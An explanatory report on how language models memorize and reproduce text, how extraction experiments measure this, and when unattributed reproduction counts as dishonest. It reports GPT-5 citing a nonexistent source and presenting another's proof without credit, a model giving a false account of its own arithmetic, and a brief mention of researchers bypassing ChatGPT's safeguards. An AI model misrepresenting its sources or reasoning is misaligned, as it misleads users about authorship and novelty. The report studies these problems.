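# Detecting when language models pass off reproduced text as original reasoning

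## What reproduction is and how it gets into an answer

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write by training on enormous collections of text. Much of their output is new, but some of it is reproduction: a passage, proof or argument that somebody else published, in the same words or different ones. Reproduction is unattributed when the answer names no source and a reader would take the content to be the model's own work.

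*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) includes an account by the computer scientists Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan of a case of this that they encountered while using OpenAI's GPT-5. They had wondered for years about a problem in coding theory. A check is a set of lines drawn between some of n points. A clique consists of all the lines between two or more of those points, and a check catches a clique if they share an odd number of lines. The problem is to find the smallest number of checks such that every possible clique is caught by at least one. GPT-5 first answered that it takes about n checks and gave several faulty arguments, one of which cited a forum answer that did not exist. When Guruswami and Gopalan objected, it output a short, correct proof that at least n/2 checks (rounded down) are necessary. They then found a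 construction showing that this many are also enough, and believed they had an exact solution to an open question.

GPT-5's proof of the lower bound was the same as the one Noga Alon had posted nearly three years earlier in *Graph-codes* (2023). The proof gives each point a variable that equals 1 if the point belongs to the clique and 0 if not. The number of lines a clique shares with a check is then a quadratic polynomial in those variables, and the check misses the clique when that number is even. The proof also adds a linear equation that forces the clique to have an even number of points. With r checks, the degrees of all these equations add up to 2r + 1. If that sum is smaller than n, the number of points, the Chevalley–Warning theorem, a classical result about polynomial equations, guarantees an even number of solutions. Setting every variable to 0 is one solution, so there must be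 another, and it describes a clique that every check misses.

A mathematician who knew the theorem well might find that argument unaided, so the match alone doesn't show where GPT-5 got it. Guruswami and Gopalan concluded only that it "appears" to have reproduced Alon's proof. A fresh query asked GPT-5 Pro, a stronger version, what it knew about the question, whereas the original query had asked for the number. GPT-5 Pro gave the right answer and cited Alon's theorem.

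### How a specific passage gets into the weights

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, appends it and repeats the step. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) gives the example of a model trained on fairy tales, for which the most likely token after "once upon a" is "time". The model's learning is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts to make the real next token in the training text more probable.

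This procedure does not distinguish between learning English and learning a particular English paragraph. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) describes the weights as holding statistical relationships. For some passages, those relationships are strong enough for the model to generate the passage itself.

The probability that a model outputs a given passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it. If each token in a fifty-token passage has a probability of 0.5, the chance of getting the whole passage is about one in a quadrillion. At 0.9 per token it is half a percent, and at 0.99 it is 60%. A long exact match is therefore very hard to explain by luck, unless the context left almost no choice of wording at each step.

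Repetition is the most intuitive cause. Each time a passage recurs in the training data, training makes the same continuations more likely. The survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) cites work in which models trained on data containing duplicates generated ten times as much memorized text as models trained on deduplicated data. The effect also grows faster than the number of copies, and models seldom reproduce text that occurs only rarely. When Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, let models write without a prompt, most of the training text the models reproduced was duplicated licences, code and templates. The size of the training set matters too. *Hubble* (2025) trained models of two sizes on 100 billion and 500 billion tokens and established that models memorize the same inserted passage less strongly when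 the training set is larger, an effect it calls dilution.

Model size is another cause. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, found that the share of training text a model reproduces rises log-linearly with model size, by a roughly constant amount each time the size is multiplied by the same factor. In the experiments of *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026), exact recall from random points in a text was too rare in a model with one billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) for a reliable comparison with a three-billion-parameter model. Bigger models have more room to store text. Measurements on small models in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) put the capacity at around 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter. If that rate holds at larger scales, OLMo 3 32B, with 32 billion parameters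 and about six trillion tokens of training text, has room for around a fiftieth of a bit per token, which is too little to store all of that text word for word.

Reproduction also depends on the prompt. Carlini and colleagues found that the more of a passage the user supplies, the more reliably the model reproduces the rest, and that this rise is also log-linear. Models reproduce some passages when given 100 tokens of context but not when given 50. Barmina and colleagues compared prompts made of the first 50 tokens of a training document with ordinary sentences that did not occur in the training data. The longest run each output shared with that data averaged 25 to 32 tokens for the training-document prompts and 13 to 18 for the ordinary sentences. Someone who pastes in a theorem exactly as a paper states it is therefore, without meaning to, giving the model a better cue than someone who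 describes the problem loosely.

### Memorization, regurgitation and extraction

People use *memorization*, *regurgitation* and *extraction* interchangeably, which causes many disputes. Cooper and Grimmelmann define them separately. A model has *memorized* a piece of training data if someone can reconstruct from the model, by any means, a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece. *Regurgitation* occurs when the model outputs such a copy, whatever the user intended. *Extraction* is regurgitation that the user set out to cause.

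Memorization is thus a property of the model, fixed during training, while the other two are events in its output. When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI in 2023, it gave examples of GPT-4 continuing its articles nearly word for word. OpenAI objected that the prompts were manipulative. That objection is relevant to whether the episode should be called extraction, but it doesn't show that the articles were absent from the weights, because the prompts didn't contain the continuations.

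A model that regurgitates a passage must have memorized it, but a model can also memorize a passage that no one manages to extract. Cooper and Grimmelmann compare this to Google Books, which stores complete scans in its database but withholds one page in ten from public view.

A match between a model's output and an existing text is evidence that the model's weights contain the text only if the match is long enough and the prompt didn't supply the text. According to Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, researchers generally require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words. A shorter match may be a stock phrase that any competent model would produce. To illustrate a prompt that supplies the text, Cooper describes a user who types "Repeat after me" and then the first line of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.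 The chatbot's reply matches the book but isn't evidence that the weights contain the line.

All three terms refer to near-exact copies. They do not cover a proof that a model has rewritten in new notation, though such a proof may still be unattributed reproduction.

### Recalled from the weights or fetched from the web

Many chatbots can search the web during a conversation. The software fetches a page and places its text in the context window, the text the model works from, and the model can then copy from the page without having memorized it. Rijo (2026) points out in *Explaining regurgitation* that the result looks identical to regurgitation. He cites CNN's lawsuit against the AI search company Perplexity, in which CNN says Perplexity's browser assistant reproduced a paywalled article while the subscription prompt was still on the screen.

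Fetched text and text recalled from the weights need different checks. For fetched text, an investigator can normally use the log of searches and opened pages to see whether the model retrieved the source, then check whether the answer credited it. Recall from the weights leaves no such record. The investigator has to find the source independently, show that the match is too long or too unusual to be a coincidence, and rule out a search, the user's prompt or an uploaded file as the source of the text. Running the question again with search switched off can show that the weights were enough to produce the passage, but a failure to reproduce it doesn't rule out recall, because the model may generate a different answer each time.

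Sébastien Bubeck, then at OpenAI, ran such checks in his own experiment. He gave GPT-5 Pro the first version of a paper on convex optimization and asked it to improve the main bound, knowing that a later version with the best possible bound was already online. He had picked a paper too recent to be in the training data, and he read the model's reasoning traces, the working it writes before answering, to confirm that it had not searched the web. He also compared its proof with the published one and found a different argument that reached a weaker bound. Guruswami and Gopalan describe no comparable check, so Alon's proof could have reached them through either the training data or a web search.

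### Four degrees of reproduction

Which methods might detect reproduced text depends on how much of the source survives in the output. The following sentence comes from an invented essay on town planning: "A town that moves its market to the bypass does not lose its shoppers all at once: it first loses the people who came for something else and bought bread on the way." A model could reproduce it in any of these forms.

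| Degree | The model's output | Longest run of words shared with the source |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | A town that moves its market to the bypass does not lose its shoppers all at once: it first loses the people who came for something else and bought bread on the way. | 33 |
| Near-verbatim | A town that moves its market to the ring road does not lose its shoppers all at once: it first loses the people who came for something else and bought a loaf on the way. | 20 |
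| Paraphrase | When a market relocates to the edge of town, custom drains away gradually, starting with visitors who had other errands and picked up groceries in passing. | 2 |
| Borrowed idea or argument | Counts of loyal customers will not show whether a new site for the market is failing, because incidental trade goes first. | 1 |

Near-verbatim copying always needs a stated limit, here perhaps four changed words, to separate it from paraphrase. The verbatim copy, at 33 words, is too short to meet the usual standard for proving memorization. It could still be reproduction, and a reader who found the essay would have good reason to think so, but proving it would take more evidence than this one sentence.

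The last row keeps none of the wording, only the reasoning that passing trade leaves before regular trade does. Alon's proof belongs in this row, based on what Guruswami and Gopalan report, because they compared arguments and not sentences. Other mathematicians have made similar complaints. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI released ten results from its Astra model, including a better estimate of how densely balls can pack in spaces of very high dimension. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, the proof depends on an argument that was presented as new but that Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator had published in 2016. OpenAI replied that it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates to the paper. A contributor to *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance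 conjecture* (2026), a set of comments on an earlier OpenAI result in geometry, wrote that the AI's paper failed to reference closely related ideas in the literature.

Honest experts will also disagree most about borrowed ideas. An answer should cite Alon if it reuses his particular way of setting up the equations, but not merely for using the Chevalley–Warning theorem. Deciding where common technique stops and someone's own idea begins takes knowledge of the field.

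### What a test result is worth

Several kinds of methods apply to these cases. Text matching searches a collection of known texts for strings shared with the output, usually n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. Paraphrase detection compares meaning instead of wording. Authorship verification uses style to decide whether two texts have the same author. Universities have their own methods against contract cheating, in which a student submits work that someone else wrote for them, often for pay. Tests for recalled reasoning alter a familiar problem to see whether the model's solution adapts to the change or still follows the original version.

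Three numbers determine how far to trust a flag from any of these tests. *Sensitivity* is the share of outputs containing unattributed reproduction that the test flags. The *false-positive rate* is the share of original outputs that it flags. The *base rate* is the share of all outputs that contain unattributed reproduction.

Suppose an editor screens 1,000 answers, the base rate of unattributed reproduction is 2%, and the test has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. Twenty answers contain unattributed reproduction, and the test catches 18 of them. It also flags 49 of the 980 original answers, so only 27% of the 67 flags are correct. If the editor instead screens 1,000 answers that already look suspicious, and 30% of those contain unattributed reproduction, the same test produces 270 correct flags and 35 wrong ones, so 89% of the flags are correct.

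Short matches can also occur without memorization, because some text is predictable. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave the open model OLMo 2 32B the beginnings of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it completed the next ten tokens exactly. It did so for about 7.5% of passages from its training data and about 1.8% of comparable passages that it had never seen and so could not have memorized. Since matches were rare even on training text, roughly 24% of them were due to predictability alone. The researchers propose running the same procedure on matched unseen text first and using the results to set the threshold for memorization. This limits false accusations but doesn't reduce missed cases, because a passage that falls below the threshold may still be in the weights even if that particular prompt doesn't extract it.

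## When unattributed reproduction is dishonest

A correct flag establishes that an answer gives back an existing text or argument. It doesn't establish that the answer misled anyone. Nobody expects a chatbot to credit the inventor of long division. Before calling an answer dishonest, an examiner has to show four things:

1. The content has an identifiable source, meaning a particular text or author and not just "the training data".
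2. The answer implies that the model produced the content itself.
3. The reader would care about the difference.
4. The answer gives no attribution.

Whether an answer implies authorship usually depends on the request. If a user asks for a new proof, or for a poem to read at a wedding, they will take the answer to be original unless it says otherwise. If they ask how people normally prove the theorem, the same proof doesn't imply that the model devised it. An examiner therefore needs to see the prompt as well as the answer.

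Whether the reader would care is partly a matter of judgement, but a practical test is whether learning the source would change what they do. They might cite someone, withdraw a paper, change a mark or choose another poem. The test also applies to people who later read the text without seeing the chat, such as a journal's referees.

The examiner doesn't need to settle what the model knew or wanted. An answer can be dishonest because it presents reproduced text as original reasoning, regardless of who is to blame.

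### Where honesty and copyright part

Here is how the criterion applies to five cases, with the position under US copyright law alongside.

| What the model outputs | Dishonest about authorship? | Copyright problem? |
|---|---|---|
| A proverb, in a piece of advice | No. It has no known author and readers recognize it | No |
| Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, in reply to a homework question | No. Readers expect the standard proof | No, unless the wording closely follows a particular textbook |
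| Eight lines by Christina Rossetti, who died in 1894, as a new wedding poem | Yes | No. The poem is in the public domain |
| Three paragraphs of a newspaper column, licensed by the AI company, as the model's own analysis | Yes | No, if the licence covers this use |
| The argument of one obscure paper, in fresh wording | Yes | Usually not. Copyright doesn't cover ideas |

Whether reproducing the proverb or Euclid without attribution is dishonest could depend on the request. Someone who pays for an original advertising slogan and receives "a stitch in time saves nine" has a fair complaint, even though no author has lost anything.

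The two standards give different results in the last three rows. US copyright law protects a work's expression for a limited time, and it excludes ideas, methods and discoveries however original they are. Those limits are meant to let other people build on earlier work, and they don't affect whether a bride's brother believes the poem he is reading aloud is new. In *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003), a company had copied a television series whose copyright had lapsed, edited it and sold it under its own name. The US Supreme Court ruled that federal trademark law didn't give the original makers a claim over the missing credit either. Many other countries give authors a separate right to credit, and in France that right never expires, so the Rossetti poem might raise a legal question there.

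A licence settles matters only between the AI company and the newspaper. Even if the newspaper had agreed to go without credit, the reader would still wrongly believe that the model did the analysis, and might therefore trust its judgement on the next question.

A chatbot can also be honest and still infringe copyright, as it might by reciting the whole of a recent song and naming the songwriter. Because honesty and copyright are separate standards, showing that a text is licensed or in the public domain doesn't answer a charge of dishonesty, and a finding of dishonesty isn't evidence of infringement.

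Unattributed reproduction from an obscure paper is the hardest of the five cases to prove. If a dozen papers use the same argument, it probably has no single source that an answer should credit, so the examiner has to find something in the answer that appears in only one of them. This case may also do the most harm, because few readers will recognize the argument and credit is most of what the author stood to gain from publishing it.

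### "I derived this", silence, and invented working

Answers can mislead about authorship in different ways, and each calls for different evidence.

The clearest case is a false statement about how the model reached its answer, such as "I derived this from first principles". An examiner has to establish where the reasoning came from to show that the statement is false. This is easy with a log of the pages the model opened and much harder without one, especially if the answer shares a source's ideas but not its wording.

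If a model outputs a reproduced proof without mentioning its source, every sentence in the answer may be true. The case for calling the answer dishonest then depends entirely on what the request and the setting led the reader to assume, and reasonable people may disagree about that.

Giving a false account of how an answer was reached is a separate fault from failing to credit a source. If a model finds a formula on a web page and then writes that it tried small cases, noticed a pattern and generalized, that account is false even if the answer also credits the page. A model can also give a false account of an answer it didn't copy. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly gave 95 as the sum of 36 and 59 and, when asked how, described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. In the paper's trace of the computation inside the model,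 one pathway estimated the rough size of the sum and another worked out the last digit.

Invented working is therefore a reason to distrust a model's account of how it reached an answer, but it isn't evidence of reproduction. A fluent derivation is also weak evidence that the model derived anything. Outsiders can rarely compare the account with the model's actual working. Some models generate a hidden chain of thought before answering, and users see at most a summary of it, according to the October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave (OpenAI, 2025).

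### Mossel's charge of automated plagiarism

*LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, by the mathematician Elchanan Mossel (2026), makes the fullest case for treating all this as plagiarism. It describes two competing accounts of language models: in one, they absorb the public record and reason from it to new knowledge, and in the other, they retrieve other people's work and present it as their own. Mossel argues that in science the second amounts to plagiarism, because a proof or a way of framing a problem is somebody's contribution, and plagiarism means reproducing such a contribution without attribution. He exempts common knowledge and answers that credit their sources correctly, so he presumably wouldn't count the proverb or Euclid as plagiarism either.

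He calls the result "automated plagiarism", meaning misattribution caused by how models generate text, not by any researcher's intent. Models, he writes, generally keep no record linking their output to the documents behind it. A user who asks for references may get invented ones, and even when a model has searched the web, its bibliography may not match where the content came from. Since the public can't search the training data, a researcher can't easily tell a synthesis of many papers from a paraphrase of one, and many will assume they have something new.

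Mossel observes that the false claim often does not appear in the model's output, because the misattribution is "laundered through the user". Models typically do not call a derivation their own discovery. When the user asks whether the result is known, the model reports that it could not find the result by searching, and the user then declares it new.

It is easy to see why this works, because a failed search sounds like better evidence than it is. Suppose that half of the results a model offers on some kind of question are already in the literature, and that its search finds an existing result 60% of the time. Out of 100 results, 50 are old, and the search misses 20 of those. It also finds nothing for the 50 that are new. So of the 70 results for which the model truthfully reports finding nothing, 20 are old, or 29%. A user who announces all 70 as discoveries will be wrong more than a quarter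 of the time without anyone having told a lie. (If the model never ran a search, "I could not find it" is simply a false statement, and a log would expose it.)

Disclosing the use of AI doesn't solve this. Mossel notes that he used Claude and Gemini in writing his paper, which is good practice, but such a note credits the tools and not the people whose work they may have reproduced.

Guruswami and Gopalan's experience was close to what he describes, but not identical. By their account, they mistakenly believed the result was new because GPT-5 did not mention Alon and because of their own expectations, not because of a report of a failed search.

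Mossel's argument is weaker when he applies Karl Popper's principle that a scientific claim must be refutable. He argues that claims of machine reasoning fail this test because the companies keep the evidence private. They also keep updating their models, so even the original team may be unable to repeat an experiment. Many chatbots carry over information from earlier chats, so the transcript of a single conversation may leave out something the user supplied previously. For any discovery credited to an AI, he therefore wants the training code, a searchable copy of the training data, the model itself, and the full transcript of prompts and responses made public. He thinks the data matter most, and points out that IBM has released them for its Granite models.

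Those requests are sensible, but the argument treats two claims as one. A single earlier paper can refute the claim that a result is new, which is how Guruswami and Gopalan learned of their mistake. But outsiders can't check without the training data whether the model worked the result out without having seen it. Someone who alleges plagiarism faces the same obstacle. Mossel writes that an output is evidence of reasoning or of plagiarism depending on whether one can point to a near-duplicate in the training data. But, as with Alon's proof, the presence of a near-duplicate doesn't prove that the model used it. Failing to find one doesn't rule out plagiarism either, since, as Mossel himself says, the source may be in another language or formulation.

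His paper also gives little evidence of how often automated plagiarism happens. He writes that models "frequently" present other people's arguments as their own, but the experiments he cites measured verbatim text. He says only that he expects the same for ideas and proofs. The paper does make a good case that such plagiarism can happen and would be hard to notice.

### No record, no intent, no claim

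A model with no record of a source can be excused for not naming the author, but not for implying that there isn't one. It could still say, "This may be a known result, and I can't tell where it comes from." The objection that models lack such records draws on Mossel's own account of how they work, and it is often right about text recalled from the weights. But a model that has just fetched a page still has the source in its context window, and GPT-5 Pro was able to name Alon. Mossel raises as an open research question whether recalling something without its attribution is computationally much easier than recalling it with one.

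Pressing a model for a source may lead it to invent one. An invented citation, like the nonexistent forum answer GPT-5 cited, is worse than none because it gives credit to the wrong source and makes the answer look checked.

An answer that reproduces text without attribution still needs correcting even if the model didn't mean to deceive anybody. People can plagiarize without meaning to, and we still expect them to put it right when they find out. However, lying is usually defined as saying something you believe to be false in order to mislead, and it is contested whether a language model believes or intends anything, so there is good reason to avoid the word "lie" in a report on an answer.

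People sometimes remember an idea but forget its source and take it for their own, which psychologists call cryptomnesia. Alan Brown and Dana Murphy tested this in *Cryptomnesia* (1989) by having groups of four take turns naming members of a category, such as musical instruments. Later, each person tried to recall their own items and then to come up with new ones. Although told not to repeat other people's items, they did so in roughly 3% to 9% of their responses, most often taking the item from whoever had spoken just before them. In later experiments by Richard Marsh, Joshua Landau and Jason Hicks (1997), people plagiarized less when the task made them consider where each idea had come from.

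Courts have dealt with cryptomnesia too. In 1976 a US federal judge found that George Harrison had subconsciously copied the Chiffons' song "He's So Fine" in "My Sweet Lord", and held him liable. Good faith doesn't undo the copying, either in copyright law or as a matter of honesty, though most people would think much less badly of Harrison than of a deliberate thief.

Some mathematicians apply the idea of cryptomnesia to AI and speak of "subconscious plagiarism." The comparison is helpful up to a point, since unintentional reproduction is an ordinary failing that has been named and studied. The finding about considering sources also has a possible parallel in GPT-5 Pro, which cited Alon when asked what it knew rather than only for the number. This is a single case with a stronger model, so it may mean little. The comparison is limited because a person with cryptomnesia once heard the idea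 and might still remember hearing it, while training need not leave a model with anything like a memory of having read a paper.

Intent can also come from the user. Mossel imagines someone instructing an AI agent to survey a conference's latest papers and combine the results into a new submission. In that case, the person who submits the paper is dishonest, whatever the model's state of mind.

The strongest objection is that readers often don't take an answer as a claim to originality. Someone who asks how vaccines work wants established knowledge and would find a footnote on every sentence tiresome. This is correct, and it is why the criterion requires an implied claim of authorship, which a great many answers don't make. But an answer to a request for something new does make that claim, and the setting can also imply it. If a company advertises that its model makes discoveries, a mathematician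 who gets an unfamiliar proof from that model has some reason to think the model discovered it.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

An AI company's own rules are another standard for judging its model's answers. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 29, 2026) reorganized the company's Spec around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. A model that copied a page plainly breaks this rule if it says "I derived this" or makes up a story about trying small cases. Not mentioning the source is less clearly a violation. The best basis for objecting to it may be a different value, care, which includes following relevant social and professional norms. Crediting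 sources is a norm in mathematics and journalism, but much less so in a birthday toast.

An earlier change is relevant to Mossel's scenario. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an August 2026 update that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". A user who writes "since this theorem is new, help me draft the announcement" is relying on an unsupported premise. A model following the guidance should point out that a failed search doesn't establish novelty.

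The February 2025 edition addressed omission more directly. It prohibited models from misleading users by deliberately withholding information that would materially change their understanding, and called this lying by omission. The word "deliberately" leaves a gap, because a model that outputs Alon's proof without connecting it to Alon anywhere in its working hasn't deliberately withheld his name. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October 2026 text with its predecessor and found the two similar in philosophy and in practice.

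*On OpenAI's Model Spec* quotes a rule from the first Spec (2024) that the assistant "must respect creators, their work, and their intellectual property rights". That rule protects whoever owns the work, so it doesn't help a reader who is given a Rossetti poem as new, because the poem is in the public domain.

The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Spec ranks rules by who may override them. Avoiding violations of the law is among the purposes of the top level, which no user can override. The February 2025 rule against misleading users was a default that a user could explicitly override. There are decent reasons to allow this, since a person who commissions a speech to deliver under their own name doesn't want a credit line and isn't deceived about who wrote it. But it means OpenAI protected the legal duty more strongly than the duty to be truthful about authorship.

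The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models rules out white lies, as well as false impressions that a model intentionally creates through technically true statements or selective framing. That would cover a model that said "I found no earlier result" when its own reasoning had named one. These rules apply only to sincere assertions, so a poem in a role-play the user has set up isn't a lie. The constitution also asks Claude to share relevant information by default, which is a reason to mention a known source without being asked. It asks Claude to care about creators' rights and not help anyone infringe them, while treating analysis, brief quotation and parody as generally legitimate. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's document emphasizes character and virtue, whereas OpenAI's principles are rules of action.

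The difference between the two companies' approaches matters less when a model gives no sign of recognizing that it is reproducing text. Both companies define deception largely by intent, so the model must still be open about its uncertainty. An answer that presents a proof as certainly new, when the model had no way to know that, falls short of both standards whether or not the proof came from a paper. An examiner can't infer from these standards how the model actually behaved. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, according to Newsroom America.

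## What extraction experiments have recovered

In an extraction experiment, a researcher picks a text that was probably in the training data, prompts the model in a way meant to bring it out, and checks how much of it the model reproduces. These experiments are the best evidence that models store particular texts. People also cite them in arguments about models' everyday answers, but the experiments weren't designed to settle those arguments.

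### Prefix, suffix and continuation

Researchers call the standard test discoverable extraction. It has four steps:

1. Take a run of 100 tokens from a text in the training data.
2. Split it into a prefix (the first 50 tokens) and a suffix (the last 50).
3. Give the model the prefix alone and have it write 50 more tokens, always taking the likeliest next token. This is greedy decoding.
4. Compare the continuation with the suffix. An exact match counts as a successful extraction.

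The test suits base models, which continue the text they are given. Chatbots have had further training to hold a conversation, so they tend to reply to a prefix instead of continuing it.

Greedy decoding gives the same continuation every time, so a test that uses it scores each passage as a success or a failure, and a failure can be misleading. *How much more extraction risk do we find*, by Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*, with a prefix that begins "They were careless people, Tom and Daisy". The greedy continuation from Llama 1 13B, an open model from Meta, matches Fitzgerald's text until the very end, where it has an ellipsis instead of a full stop, so the test scores it as a failure. But chatbots usually choose each token at random, with more probable tokens chosen more often. With this method, Llama 1 13B produces Fitzgerald's exact continuation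 about one time in seven.

Cases like this are a reason to measure the probability itself, as Hayes and colleagues proposed in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024). The researcher runs the prefix and the real suffix through the model once, without generating any text, and multiplies together the probabilities of the suffix tokens.

Suppose one draw yields the suffix with probability *p*. Then *n* independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and at least one of them produces it with probability

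1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.01, the chance of producing the passage at least once in *n* = 100 draws is about 63%, and reaching 95% takes around 300 draws. With *p* = 0.001, reaching 95% takes around 3,000. Two of the studies below use 0.001 as the cut-off for calling a passage extractable. This is stricter than it may sound, because to reach it over 50 tokens a model must give the correct token a probability of about 87% on average (the geometric mean).

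The usual minimum of 50 tokens is meant to exclude predictable text. With ten-token suffixes, as described earlier, predictability could account for about a quarter of OLMo 2 32B's matches on training text. In the same paper, *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues also ran the test with 50-token suffixes. OLMo completed 0.74% of the training passages, down from about 7.5%. It also completed one of the 5,000 passages meant to be new to it, but that passage turned out to have been in the training data, which suggests that nearly all the matches in the longer test reflect memorization rather than predictability.

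Fifty is still a convention. Forty tokens of peculiar phrasing could be better evidence than sixty tokens of a standard software licence.

In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, which recovered hundreds of passages word for word from OpenAI's GPT-2. Carlini and several of the same researchers then used prefixes and suffixes to measure how recall grows with model size and prompt length. Their results are given earlier in this report. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues bypassed ChatGPT's safeguards. They didn't have its training data, so they counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens with a large collection of text that OpenAI had probably used. The longest match was slightly over 4,000 characters.

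*Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes the prefix test as a loose upper bound on what an attacker could recover, and attacks like the early ones as a loose lower bound. The prefix test gives the model half of the real passage, which an attacker may not have.

### Two hundred books and fourteen open models

Because an average extraction rate is a poor guide to any one text, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) measured books one at a time in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They took 200 titles from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that Meta and others used for training. They drew half at random and chose the rest deliberately, including bestsellers, obscure titles and books by authors who were suing Meta.

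The researchers slid a 100-token window through each book ten characters at a time, which gives about 27,000 overlapping windows for *The Great Gatsby*. For each window, they computed the probability that the model would produce the suffix given the prefix. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall inside at least one suffix whose probability exceeds a chosen threshold.

Most of the fourteen models had memorized little or nothing of most of the books. Even from Llama 3.1 70B, which had memorized the most, only about 0.6% of randomly chosen Books3 passages could be extracted. These coverage figures for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors suing Meta, show how widely memorization varied between books.

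| Model | Book | Suffix probability at least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Models of similar size from different companies also differ in how much of a book they memorize. At the 0.001 cut-off, coverage of *The Alchemist* was about 49% for Llama 3.1 70B, 6% for Qwen 2.5 72B and 4% for DeepSeek V1 67B. All three models were trained on Books3, so a book's presence in the training data doesn't imply that a model memorized it.

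The researchers ran two checks for false positives. The first used Phi 4, a model whose developers hadn't trained it on whole copyrighted books. The only passages it yielded from Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* were well-known quotations, such as lines from the King James Bible. The second used books published in 2025, after Llama's training had ended. In one of them, *Great Big Beautiful Life*, every passage of the author's own prose had a probability below one in a quadrillion.

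Low coverage is harder to interpret. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* was about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes but nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. Someone who ran only the standard 50-token test would have concluded that the model hadn't memorized most of the novel.

Cooper and colleagues separately tested whether Llama 3.1 70B could recite *Harry Potter* from start to finish. High coverage doesn't by itself mean that a model can do this, because each window begins with fresh text from the book. They gave the model the words "Mr. and Mrs." and the letter D, then repeatedly fed its output back to it. This produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, scoring 0.992 on a similarity scale where 1 is identical. However, their software supplied the chapter headings, because the model tended to stop at the end of a chapter.

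*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* later showed that a model can memorize much more text than anyone could practically extract. For each of several books, the researchers took a newer book by the same author, which Llama 3.1 70B couldn't have seen, and found the highest probability the model gave to any passage in it. They counted passages in the older book above that threshold as memorized. By this standard, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book was likely to come out word for word within 100,000 draws per passage. The highest threshold for any of the books was 10⁻²¹. At that probability, a 95% chance of producing the passage would take a thousand draws a second for nearly seven times the age of the universe.

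The books that researchers have extracted in full are among the most widely copied texts in the world, so the figures for *Harry Potter* are a poor guide to whether a model can recite an obscure mathematics paper. That question is closer to what most people checking a suspicious proof need to know.

### What exact matching had missed

As in the *Gatsby* example, a single punctuation mark can turn a successful extraction into a failure. Counting near-copies is difficult because there are so many. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token suffix has more than a trillion variants that differ from it in at most two places. Estimating their combined probability can take about 100,000 samples per passage.

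*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster way to estimate how likely a model is to reproduce a passage nearly verbatim. A program extends the 20 most likely partial continuations one token at a time, then adds up the probabilities of the finished continuations that are within five token insertions, deletions or substitutions of the real suffix. The total is a minimum because the program can miss some near-copies.

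One extraction experiment tested OLMo 2 32B on passages from 10,000 Wikipedia articles in its training data. The share of passages that counted as extractable depended heavily on the test used.

| Test | Exact match | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy continuation | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.001 | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The traditional test missed at least three-quarters of the passages that the most inclusive test found. Extraction rates stayed close to zero on Wikipedia text written after the model was trained, so the additional passages weren't just coincidental matches.

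The gap grew with model size. When Llama 2 was tested on *The Great Gatsby*, 76 passages were extractable only if near-copies counted in the 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 1,606 in the 70-billion-parameter model. Under the sampling settings, 1,289 of those 1,606 passages could not appear word for word. On average, a near-copy of each of the 1,606 appeared in about one draw in twelve. Many of the differences were in spelling, punctuation or the spacing around a dash, possibly because the model had trained on several editions.

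An examiner should not rule out reproduction just because an answer differs from its source by a few characters, since the model may be able to reproduce the passage only as a near-copy.

### Four commercial models

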